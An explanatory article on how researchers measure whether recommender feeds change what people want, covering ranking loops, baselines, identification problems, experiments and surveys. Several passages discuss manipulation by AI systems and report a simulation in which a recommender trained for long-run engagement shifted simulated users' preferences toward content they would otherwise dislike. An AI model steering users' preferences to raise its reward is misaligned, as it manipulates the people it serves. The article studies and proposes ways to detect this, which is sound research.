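# Measuring whether recommender systems change what people want

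## What it means for a feed to change what people want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on an online service, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or share. They arrange the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Amazon was using one by the late 1990s. Social networks adopted them later. Twitter, for example, showed posts in chronological order until 2016. TikTok, whose main page shows videos that software picks for each viewer, now reports more than a billion users a month.

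What people watch on these services often shifts. Someone who joins to follow a football club may, a year later, watch mostly boxing, follow several political commentators and distrust a newspaper she used to read. The feed may have changed her, or she may have had a latent preference for boxing, a liking that existed before her behaviour showed it, and would have come to distrust the newspaper anyway. Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart with surveys, statistical models, automated accounts and experiments. Their results are hard to compare unless we know what each study measured and what it counted as a change.

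### The recommendation loop

Nearly every large feed relies on predictions of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that companies care about revenue and whether people keep coming back, but neither goal helps software choose a post for a particular user at a given moment. Clicks and viewing time are available immediately for every item, so companies use them as proxies for those goals. In 2023 Facebook combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube used expected watch time. YouTube had relied on clicks until 2012, which made misleading thumbnails common on the site.

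X (2026) has published a description of its own system that shows the steps. The software fetches a user's recent engagement history. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from everywhere else. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. A weighted sum turns those probabilities into a single score:

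score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. For example, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.35 and ranks higher, although it is less likely to get a like. The system then does some filtering, adjusts the ranking to keep one author from filling the page, and shows the top posts. It adds whatever the user does with them to her engagement history, and the process repeats.

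The Knight Institute calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves data on more than half a million of them. She doesn't have to declare any interests. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok starts by drawing inferences from signals such as how long someone watches a video, whereas older networks started from the friends and accounts a new user chose.

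Each turn of the loop can therefore change both the system's stored estimate of the user and the user herself. Either change affects what she watches next. If she watches chess videos through a week of flu, chess may fill her feed for a month after she has lost interest, and she will click on some of it because it is there. This effect is called system memory, and to an outside observer it looks much like a new taste. The system can also underestimate a latent preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that the feed then rarely offers the content in question, so the user generates hardly any data that could correct the mistake.

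### Four things a study can measure

The easiest thing to measure is behaviour on the platform, such as what people click, how long they watch and whom they follow. Researchers may instead study taste, the preference for one kind of content over another; beliefs, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether crime has risen; or attitudes, including feelings towards groups. In political research the usual example of an attitude is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Surveys often measure this warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

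Behaviour is an unreliable guide to taste because people's choices also depend on what they are offered. The software controls much of a user's exposure, which is the set of items she sees rather than the set she picks. People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a post can gain clicks by moving up the page even if nobody likes it any better. A user's taste may also change without affecting her behaviour. For example, she may have grown fond of long documentaries but show no sign of it because her feed contains none.

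Choices also depend on beliefs. A man may stop clicking on health videos because he has concluded that they are unreliable, while caring about his health as much as ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a long dispute over how choices relate to preferences. "Mentalists" hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so choices are only evidence of preferences. The behaviourist tradition in economics treats preferences as nothing more than patterns in choice. The worry that a feed might change clicks without changing tastes, or tastes without changing clicks, makes most sense on the mentalist view.

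What people engage with can even conflict with what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking favoured posts that were hostile to the other political side and that users said made them feel worse about that side. Beliefs and attitudes can also change separately. For example, a voter can learn that unemployment has fallen without coming to like the government more. So an experiment that finds no change in how people feel about political parties does not show whether their tastes changed, and a rise in watch time is not evidence that their opinions changed.

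*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The same person can want one more clip at midnight and want to be someone who goes to bed at eleven. Click counts mostly reflect the wish for another clip. A questionnaire may pick up the wish for an earlier bedtime, though the wording and order of its questions can shape the answers.

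### Induced change is a comparison

People's preferences change for reasons unrelated to a feed. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology that adolescents are unusually sensitive to novelty and social approval, that older adults put more weight on close relationships, and that hunger or arousal can shift what someone wants in the moment. Comparing a person's preferences before and after a year on a platform therefore measures these changes together with any effect of the feed.

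Induced preference change is the difference between what a person wants after one course of exposure and what the same person would have wanted after another. If W(A) is how strongly she likes some kind of content at a given date after course A, and W(B) is how strongly she would have liked it at the same date after course B, the induced change is W(A) − W(B).

Suppose a woman rates cooking videos 4 out of 10 in January and 7 in June, after six months with an algorithmic feed, in which software selects and orders posts using predictions. With a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, she would have reached 6. The algorithmic feed induced 1 point of the change, and the other 2 would have happened anyway. Now suppose her rating stayed at 4 but would have fallen to 2 with the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed then made a difference of 2 points,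 even though her rating didn't change.

People do not always know their own tastes, which makes it harder to say whether a feed has changed what they want. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper, models a consumer who learns what she likes by consuming what a seller chooses to offer. Some sequences of offers reveal her preferences, while others keep her mistaken, for instance because two goods always arrive together and she cannot tell which she enjoys. Her evaluations change as she learns, but her underlying tastes do not. Suppose a feed introduces someone to boxing and she discovers that she likes it. The feed has changed what she wants if "wants" means what she would now seek out, but not if it means a liking she already had without knowing it. Both usages are reasonable, but a study that measures only what people seek out cannot show whether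 a feed changed their underlying tastes or helped them discover those tastes.

### Compared with what?

The definition needs a specific course B to compare against. "No recommender" is not specific enough, because something still has to decide which items appear and in what order. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) concludes that no baseline is correct or neutral, though some make better comparisons than others.

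The chronological feed is the most popular baseline because users chose the accounts in it themselves, though they chose them partly from earlier recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows why this matters by simulating 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. For 50 rounds, the ranking gives some accounts an unearned boost, and users follow a share of the accounts they see. The essay then compares the boosted accounts' exposure under the ranking with their exposure in a chronological feed. When the continuing boost is small, the ranking appears to reduce their exposure. This is because the earlier boost gained them followers, which raises their exposure in the chronological feed too, so the comparison subtracts that advantage.

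A random feed removes the influence of past recommendations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use one in simulations as a rough stand-in for how preferences would evolve naturally, although no one's media diet was ever a random draw from everything that exists. A feed ordered by overall popularity removes personalization but still favors content that attracts many people. Comparing a feed with an older version of its algorithm helps a company decide whether to ship an update, but gives outsiders little information about the effect of ranking itself. Leaving the platform changes how people spend their time as well as what they see.

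These comparisons can give different answers and all be correct. For example, a feed might give people the same tastes that last year's algorithm would have, but very different tastes from those they would have without the app.

The length of the comparison also matters, because the effect after six weeks may be a poor guide to the effect after two years. Stray and colleagues note that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, and that creators and rival platforms adjust as well.

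### Influence, change and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of the three terms. A feed influences someone if it has any effect on her, including on her mood or how late she stays up. Induced preference change is one kind of influence. Calling a feed manipulative is a further accusation that requires further evidence.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ingredients in the definitions that philosophers and computer scientists have offered: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing people would raise the reward a system receives in training. A system has intent, in their sense, if it reliably acts on that incentive, as if planning around the effect, whether or not it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the attempt to influence them. Harm is the hardest to define,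 because deciding which shifts in political outlook, for example, are good or bad is itself a political judgment.

Many people worry because a recommender system may have an incentive to change what users want. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them click more predictably. A system rewarded for engagement over months could therefore gain by moving users towards those preferences, while a system rewarded only for the next click has less opportunity to do so.

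A recommender system with an incentive to change what users want may still fail to do so because it has too little data or too crude a model of its users. A feed can also shift tastes as a by-product of ranking that nobody designed or trained for that purpose, so even a large measured change does not show whether the system was optimizing for it.

A change in what people want is not necessarily bad. Software that orders mathematics exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe, and some people open a music app hoping to develop new tastes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible preference change from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to using a random feed as the standard of natural change because it ignores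 meta-preferences, people's preferences about what they would like to prefer. If a user welcomes a change, its distance from what would happen under a random feed does not measure harm.

### How experiments make the comparison

No one can live through the same six months twice, so we can never observe both W(A) and W(B) for one person. Experiments get around this by randomly assigning people to feeds and comparing the groups. With enough people, the groups will start out alike on average in age, politics, latent preferences and everything else, including things no one recorded. If they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the feed is the likely cause. For example, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and measured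 both behaviour and attitudes.

The control group is the group used for comparison. Twitter kept one for years, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) drew on nearly 2 million daily active accounts that the company had randomly assigned to a chronological feed. The algorithm may indirectly influence even a group this large, because its members read posts by people who have algorithmic feeds and may write differently as a result.

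Reports of such experiments often give a confidence interval, which is a range around an estimate that expresses the uncertainty due to chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate of 1 point on the feeling thermometer, with an interval from −1 to 3, is compatible with no effect or with an effect of 3 points, but it is strong evidence against an effect of 10 points.

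The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people are spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. If thermometer scores have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is an average change of 2 points across the whole group. Everyone may have moved by 2 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 20 while the rest did not change.

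## Why the same viewing history fits changed tastes and unchanged ones

Most data about feeds comes from records of what people watched, not from experiments. Even the years of records that a large platform holds for hundreds of millions of people don't necessarily show whether their tastes changed, because the software chose what to show them partly based on what they had watched before. A shift in what someone watched could therefore reflect better predictions of their existing tastes, a change in those tastes, or both.

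Let Tₜ be a user's taste on day t, Mₜ the menu of items the feed shows her, Cₜ what she chooses from that menu, and Eₜ the system's estimate of her taste. Then:

- Cₜ depends on Mₜ and Tₜ
- Mₜ depends on Eₜ
- Eₜ depends on all her earlier menus and choices
- Tₜ₊₁ depends on Tₜ, on events outside the feed, and perhaps on Mₜ and Cₜ

The dispute is about whether the feed changes a viewer's taste. Even if it doesn't, the system still gets better at estimating her taste over time, it still bases its recommendations on that estimate, and those recommendations still affect what she chooses. Researchers can usually observe her choices and sometimes the recommendations, but never her taste.

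Suppose a user watches 60% of the combat clips her feed shows her and 30% of the cooking clips. At first, the feed shows her 10 combat clips and 90 cooking clips a day. She watches 6 combat clips and 27 cooking clips, so combat makes up 18% of what she watches. A few months later, the feed shows her 50 of each. She now watches 30 combat clips and 15 cooking clips, so combat makes up 67%. The combat share has more than tripled and she watches about a third more clips in total, but her taste hasn't changed.

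A second user's feed showed 50 clips of each kind throughout. At first she watched 12% of the combat clips and 54% of the cooking clips, and by the end she watched 60% and 30%. Her taste changed a great deal, yet she watched the same number of clips of each kind as the first user.

| | Combat, early | Cooking, early | Combat, later | Cooking, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user (taste fixed) | 6 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
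| Second user (taste changed) | 6 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Data from a million more users like these would not help, because each user's record would also fit both explanations. This is a failure of identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions don't single out one explanation, however large the sample.

### What a record of the menu adds

If researchers also know what the feed showed, they can tell these two users apart by dividing clips watched by clips shown. Data can record a preference between two items only if the person encountered both, so researchers who ignore what people encountered confuse exposure with taste. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) calls this problem "selection in observability."

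The watch rate per clip is also ambiguous. Suppose the "combat" category covers boxing and wrestling, and a user watches 80% of the boxing clips she is shown and 40% of the wrestling clips. With an even mix, she watches 60% of combat clips. If the system learns to show her only boxing, her rate rises to 80% with no change in taste. Researchers could count boxing and wrestling separately, but the system may also be getting better at choosing among boxing clips, using features the researchers haven't labeled.

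A real change in her tastes can also look like no change. If she comes to like both sports more, and would now watch 90% of boxing clips and 50% of wrestling clips, a feed that shows her one boxing clip for every three wrestling clips will leave her overall rate at 60%.

What people choose also depends on the other items they are shown. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a simulation that varied how often 25 items appeared and how popular the items beside them were. Either change could alter the preferences that statistical models inferred, even though the underlying preferences stayed the same.

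Recommendation logs also don't record everything a reader saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalized news recommendations, found that logged exposures matched same-day clicks at a rate of 11.29%, barely above the 9.13% expected from the pool of candidate articles. The matched clicks came mainly through headlines, category pages and the home feed.

*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) considers models that split a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with circumstances, such as the time of day. It proves that, without further restrictions, two such models can be "observationally equivalent", meaning that they give every possible pattern of choices the same probability, and still differ on which part is stable.

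Suppose a model scores each item by adding a stable part, a, to a variable part, b. A second model defines its "stable" part as a + b and scores items using only that. The two models predict exactly the same choices, but the second model's "stable" part changes with circumstances. The same difficulty arises when b is a change that the feed caused, although Wang and colleagues were not studying the influence of feeds.

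Added assumptions can make it possible to tell changed tastes from unchanged ones. Wang and colleagues restrict how users' circumstances may vary with known facts about them, and how those circumstances may affect preferences. Their model beat thirteen others at recommending items under changed conditions, but this doesn't confirm its split, since an equivalent model with a different split would predict equally well. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) instead assumes "biased assimilation", in which people's tastes move towards content they already like. Under that rule and some further conditions, researchers can infer users' initial preferences from their reactions, but the inference may be wrong if tastes don't follow the rule.

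### Rival explanations of a lasting change

Suppose a feed shows someone a lot of boxing for six weeks and then stops promoting it. Three months later, she still watches more boxing than she did before the six weeks. Her taste may have changed, but there are at least six other explanations.

A viewer who watched more boxing over six weeks may have known all along that she liked it, but rarely been offered any by the feed. In that case, the system only detected a taste she already had. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which viewers get extra boxing, then later offering everyone the same clips. Existing boxing fans will be about equally common in both groups, so if the extra boxing only revealed existing tastes, both groups would choose boxing about equally often.

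She may also have followed a dozen boxers, whose posts keep appearing long after the promotion ends, even in a chronological feed. Researchers can remove this influence by filtering out posts from followed accounts or by having people choose from a list outside the app.

Another possibility is that the recommender is still acting on her old clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes the lasting effects of a campaign of "sleep reminder" videos to the recommender's updated estimate of users' interests. A company could test for this by deleting the stored history of a random half of users. If their boxing viewing fell relative to everyone else's, we would know that the stored history had been sustaining it.

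Some people choose strategically to train the feed. A man may skip a cooking video he would have enjoyed because he fears getting fifty more. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* describes how a system may also teach people to behave in ways that serve its objective, which is hard to distinguish from the system learning about them or changing them. Researchers can test for strategic choices by assuring a random half of participants that their choices will not affect later recommendations and seeing whether they choose differently. They have looked for this behaviour in an experiment on an imitation platform.

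The user may have discovered an existing taste for boxing. If so, she would pick more of it from any menu, including the one offered to the comparison group. To test for this, researchers could give the comparison group a short, varied sample of boxing before the test. If the groups then choose alike, discovery is the likely explanation. The sample might also change people's tastes, so it should be no longer than necessary.

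Finally, she may open boxing videos out of habit, because that's what she does after dinner. Economists call a causal effect of past consumption on present choice "state dependence". They have statistical estimators that try to separate it from "unobserved heterogeneity", meaning lasting differences between people that the data do not record. An experiment can test for habit more directly by moving the choice to an unfamiliar setting. If people still favour boxing when they pick next week's viewing from a printed list, habit is a less plausible explanation.

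### Offering everyone the same menu

A same-menu comparison combines most of these tests. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups with different exposure, end the exposure, and wait. They then offer both groups the same items in the same order, outside the feed, and tell them their choices will not affect future recommendations.

Suppose the menu has 50 combat clips and 50 cooking clips. If people who had the combat-heavy feed and the comparison group both watch an average of 30 combat clips, the exposure had no average effect on what they choose, even if combat made up 67% of one group's recent viewing and 18% of the other's. If the first group averages 33 instead, the exposure raised the watch rate for combat clips from 60% to 66%.

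The test clips should be new to everyone, because people who have already seen a clip may skip it out of boredom. The recommender shouldn't pick them, since it would pick better combat clips for the group whose interest in combat it has more data on. Researchers should also try to test everyone they assigned to a group, including people who quit the app. If those who hated combat clips left, the remaining users would seem to have grown fonder of combat even if nobody's taste had changed.

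Choosing how long to wait before testing involves a compromise. A test on the last day of exposure may pick up a passing mood or a temporary fatigue with combat. After a year, both groups will have seen so much else that a real effect may have faded.

A difference on this test rules out revelation, followed accounts and system memory as explanations of people's choices in the test. Ruling out learning also requires giving the comparison group a sample, and ruling out habit requires making the setting unfamiliar. If the researchers find no difference, some people may still have come to like combat more while others came to like it less.

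### Predicting preference change from logs

Few outsiders can run such an experiment on a major platform, and a company may want to know how a new algorithm would affect people before trying it on them. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating the effect from logs of what users were shown and what they chose.

They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item's features as another list, x. The value of the item to her is the product x·u, which is large when the two lists point in the same direction. They don't assume a rule for how preferences change. They do assume a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item on a menu:

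probability of choosing x ∝ exp(β × x·u)

The number β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. At β = 0 she chooses at random.

A neural network takes a user's past menus and choices and assigns probabilities to her possible current preferences. The formula converts these into predicted choices from her next menu, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit what users actually chose. To forecast the effect of a new algorithm, the researchers let it select a menu, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history, and repeat. Two further networks work from her later behaviour to infer what she wanted at the beginning, then use simulation to estimate how her preferences would have developed if she'd had a different algorithm from the start, which nobody can observe.

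Carroll and colleagues then ask which changes deserve suspicion. They can't list every bad change, so they name a few "safe shifts" and measure how far a system departs from them. One is no change from the user's initial preferences, and another is whatever change would occur under a random feed. For each item the user chose, the measure compares its value to her now with its value under the safe preferences. If she values a boxing clip at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 under a random feed, that clip adds 0.7 to the distance.

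The test used simulated users, because no one knows real users' true preferences. The data were 10,000 histories, each ten steps long. Preferences were directions on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users behaved more predictably near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could benefit from shifting their preferences toward those directions. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

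The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the rules of the simulation. The researchers also compared three recommenders. The first was trained to maximize engagement with the next item. The second used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to maximize engagement over the whole series. The third used reinforcement learning but was also rewarded for choosing items that users would have valued under the two sets of safe preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences.

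| Recommender | Preferences users ended up with at each step | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole series, with safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximized engagement over the whole series did so by leading users to like things they would otherwise have slightly disliked. Accounting for safe shifts reduced that engagement by about 30% and removed most of the problem.

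These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using their learned model of users, the ranking stayed the same but the scores were less reliable. For the recommender without safe shifts, the learned model gave a total of 7.17 across the three scores, while the true total was 3.36. It also estimated the value of that recommender's recommendations under random-feed preferences at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. The learned model therefore overrated the kind of system it was supposed to flag.

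Applying the method to real logs would require several strong assumptions. The choice formula has to be roughly right, and Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. Their estimates held up when the formula was moderately wrong but got worse as the error grew. They also acknowledge that different preferences can lead to identical choices. In the simulation, a convenient assumption about the shape of the network's guesses was enough to recover good estimates, but it is not guaranteed to work for real people.

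The logs must also contain enough variety. The paper's training data used randomly drawn menus. Real menus mostly follow the system's estimate of the user, so her record can't show how she would respond to a month of something the feed rarely offers her. Real people can also close the app, whereas the simulated users had to choose something from every menu.

Better record-keeping would help with some of this. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms record each item they show along with another they could have shown and the relative probability of the two. Many recommenders involve some randomness, so these records amount to many small experiments. The paper proves that they identify average effects of exposure even when unrecorded traits influence both what users like and which pair of items they might see. A platform could use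 them to learn whether showing a boxing clip on Monday raises boxing views on Friday, though it would still have to work out whether the cause was taste, habit or its own record of past viewing.

### Learning from badly mixed experience

Learning about fixed tastes can produce some odd patterns. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* models a consumer's satisfaction with a bundle as the sum of the true values of its parts, plus random noise. She estimates the value of each part from her past experiences, much as a statistician would fit a regression. How accurate her estimates are depends on the covariance structure of her exposure, meaning which parts she tends to encounter together and which separately.

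Suppose someone watches ten clips. Eight show boxing with a particular commentator, one shows boxing without him, and one shows him covering something else. In this model, the variance of her estimate of how much she likes boxing is 0.53 times the variance of the noise. If she had instead watched five boxing clips without him and five clips of him without boxing, the variance of her estimate would be 0.20 times that of the noise. Her estimate is more precise with five boxing clips than with nine because the commentator is in none of the five, so she doesn't have to work out how much of her enjoyment was due to him.

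Suppose the woman with the badly mixed history watches another boxing clip without the commentator and enjoys it one point more than she expected. She raises her estimate for boxing by 0.35 points and lowers her estimate for the commentator by 0.31, because she now credits boxing with more of her enjoyment of the earlier clips. A survey would show a drop in her rating of the commentator, even though he wasn't in the clip and, by assumption, her taste for him hasn't changed.

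The paper proves that a viewer's estimates of her own tastes converge on the truth only if new experiences keep adding information about every combination of goods. Repeating the most common combinations, as a feed does when it favours popular content, slows learning the most. Learning can even stop on average. For example, if she overrates boxing by two points and underrates the commentator by two, a clip with both is about as good as she expects, so she has no reason to correct either mistake.

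The model assumes fixed tastes, so we can't use it to test whether real tastes are fixed, but it does suggest an experiment. Researchers could show two groups the same amount of boxing, with different commentators for one group and always the same commentator for the other. If people are learning what they already like, ratings should settle faster in the first group. If repetition alone makes people like boxing, varying the commentators should matter much less.

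### If tastes never change

Some economists would go further and explain nearly all apparent changes of taste without any change in taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They discuss someone who hears good music and comes to want more of it. On their account, she values "music appreciation", which she produces by combining listening time with skill. Listening builds the skill, so an hour of listening later yields more appreciation, and she consumes more of it. They call this accumulated skill and experience "consumption capital". They explain habit as a way to avoid searching anew for every decision, and they argue that advertising changes what people believe about a product, not what they ultimately want.

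Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put this into a formula. A person's satisfaction at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is her consumption of the good in question, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is her stock of consumption capital. Leaving out deliberate efforts to alter the stock, it changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. Someone who watches five hours of boxing a week, with δ at 0.1 per week, builds up a stock of 50. If she stops, half of it is gone in about seven weeks. The function u stays the same throughout.

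In this theory, a good is potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. A strongly addictive good can have a tipping point, where someone slightly above it consumes more and more while someone slightly below it gradually stops. So if two people have the same u, but a feed gives one of them a few extra weeks of boxing at the start, that person could end up obsessed with boxing while the other never watches it.

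This redescription of taste change is coherent, but most of the measurement problem remains. In Becker and Murphy's terms, two courses of exposure would leave a person with different values of S, and we would still have to measure the resulting difference in what she wants. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and defend it as a productive approach to economics. Comparing her choices from the same menu can't show whether u or S changed unless the theory includes a definite claim about S.

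An experiment can still measure how much the two groups' choices differ and how quickly the difference fades. If δ is 0.1 and neither group watches boxing after the exposure ends, the difference in their stocks should halve every seven weeks. If their choices still differed just as much two years later, it would be hard to attribute that to a stock that wears off at that rate. Economists could reply that δ is close to zero, but a stock that lasts that long behaves very much like a new taste.

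Consumption capital gives another reason to distrust engagement as a measure of taste. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) describes a model in which familiarity first increases enjoyment and then reduces it. A listener may skip a song because it is bad, because the style is still strange to her, or because she has heard too much of it. If a platform treats all three as signs of fixed quality, its predictions can become very accurate, but only as long as it keeps recommending the same things. Their accuracy is then weak evidence of what people would like if they had heard different music.

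The theory adds a question that the definition of induced change leaves out, which is whether people foresee the change. In Becker and Murphy's model, consumers take into account how what they consume today will affect what they want later. Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who uses heroin with accurate foresight is better off than if others had prevented them from using it. People who open a video app probably haven't planned in this way, especially as they don't know what the app will show them. Researchers could find out by asking new users how much they expect to want to watch in three months, then asking them three months later how much they want to watch.

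## Asking people: surveys and repeated panels

Researchers can use surveys to learn things that a viewing record can't show, such as whether someone was glad she watched forty boxing videos last month, what she expected of the films she scrolled past, or how she feels about people who vote differently. They can also ask about items her feed never offered, which partly avoids the problem that people can choose only from what they are shown. But people don't always know what they want, some give whatever answer makes them look good, and many don't answer at all.

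### Attitudes and priorities

Studies of feeds and politics rely heavily on the feeling thermometer. Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* gives the wording from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. Ratings above 50 mean respondents "feel favorable and warm" toward someone, ratings below 50 mean they don't, and 50 means they feel neither warm nor cold. Researchers ask about parties in the same way. A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 30 has an affective polarization score of 45. If she scores 55 a year later, she may like Republicans less or Democrats more, so it helps to look at both ratings.

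Social-distance questions are about dealing with people in person. *Hurt Feelings and Blocked Complexity in American Politics* asked respondents for "the closest relationship you would be willing to have" with a member of the other party. Other surveys ask how troubled respondents would be if a relative married someone from the other party.

Survey answers about a group depend on whom respondents picture. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, found that vague questions exaggerate hostility because people fall back on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side. This is a problem for research on feeds, because a feed may change whom people picture. If a feed shows a Democrat increasingly extreme Republicans, she may picture one of them when a survey mentions "Republicans" and give a lower rating, even though her feelings about her Republican neighbors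 haven't changed.

Researchers can also ask people to rank policy areas, with a question such as "Which of these problems should the government deal with first?" Gauthier and colleagues did this in their experiment on X because they thought priorities might be less rigid than party loyalty. Someone who moves crime up her list may care more about crime than she used to, or she may believe there is more of it. Asking her separately whether she thinks crime has risen would help distinguish the two.

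### Questions inside the feed

Platforms now put survey questions in the feed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question interrupts people, so it appears on only about 0.5% of video views.

Facebook asks some users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, so users confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on survey answers reached a precision of 63.2%. When Meta used that model to help rank videos in a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%.

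We can't tell from that rise whether anyone's tastes changed, because the two groups rated different videos, and ratings, like clicks, depend on which videos people are shown.

Meta also weights the answers because respondents differ from non-respondents. For example, if people under 25 are 40% of viewers but only 20% of respondents, each of their answers counts twice. Weighting can correct for differences the company has recorded, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones, such as mood.

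A question also has to measure what researchers think it measures. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions using almost 200,000 answers from 18 countries. One was about interests, another was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third was about how likely people were to come back to the platform for similar posts. Without survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding the question about coming back raised this to 83%, while adding either of the others made no significant difference.

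This is good evidence that people can predict whether they'll return to an app. It's weaker evidence about what they value, since someone can open an app every night and still think its videos are a waste of time. The study followed users only to the next day, and its online experiment lasted 14 days. Bakhshi and colleagues leave tracking how people's intentions change over longer periods to future work.

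Some engineers treat survey answers as the standard for judging behavioural data. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), for instance, uses questionnaires as an approximate ground truth for satisfaction. That may be fine for improving this month's ranking, but over several years a feed could change what satisfies people, which would also change the survey answers used as the standard.

People can also rate only a small fraction of what they see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked about broader values instead. They interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, they had participants build a feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose higher-quality posts than those in a feed designed to maximize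 engagement. The researchers deliberately left out four people whose behaviour matched what they said, so the study helps explain the gap but doesn't show how common it is. People may also want different posts for themselves than they would pick for an imaginary person.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues measured the gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Users went through the tweets in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

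Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, a very small difference. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So the algorithm increased use without doing much better at showing people what they said they wanted.

The researchers built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds. So people's stated preferences may be more considered than their clicks without necessarily being more fair-minded.

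The ratings have some limitations. Participants had to consider every tweet, including ones they might normally scroll past, and some may have grown tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

More importantly, the study found a mismatch at one moment, which doesn't show whether preferences changed over time. Someone who replies to hostile tweets but says she doesn't want them may have been doing both for ten years. Another user may have disliked and ignored such tweets in February, but by August be replying to them and asking for more. She would show no mismatch on either date, even though her preferences had reversed. Testing whether the algorithm causes such changes would require a same-menu comparison using tweets instead of clips.

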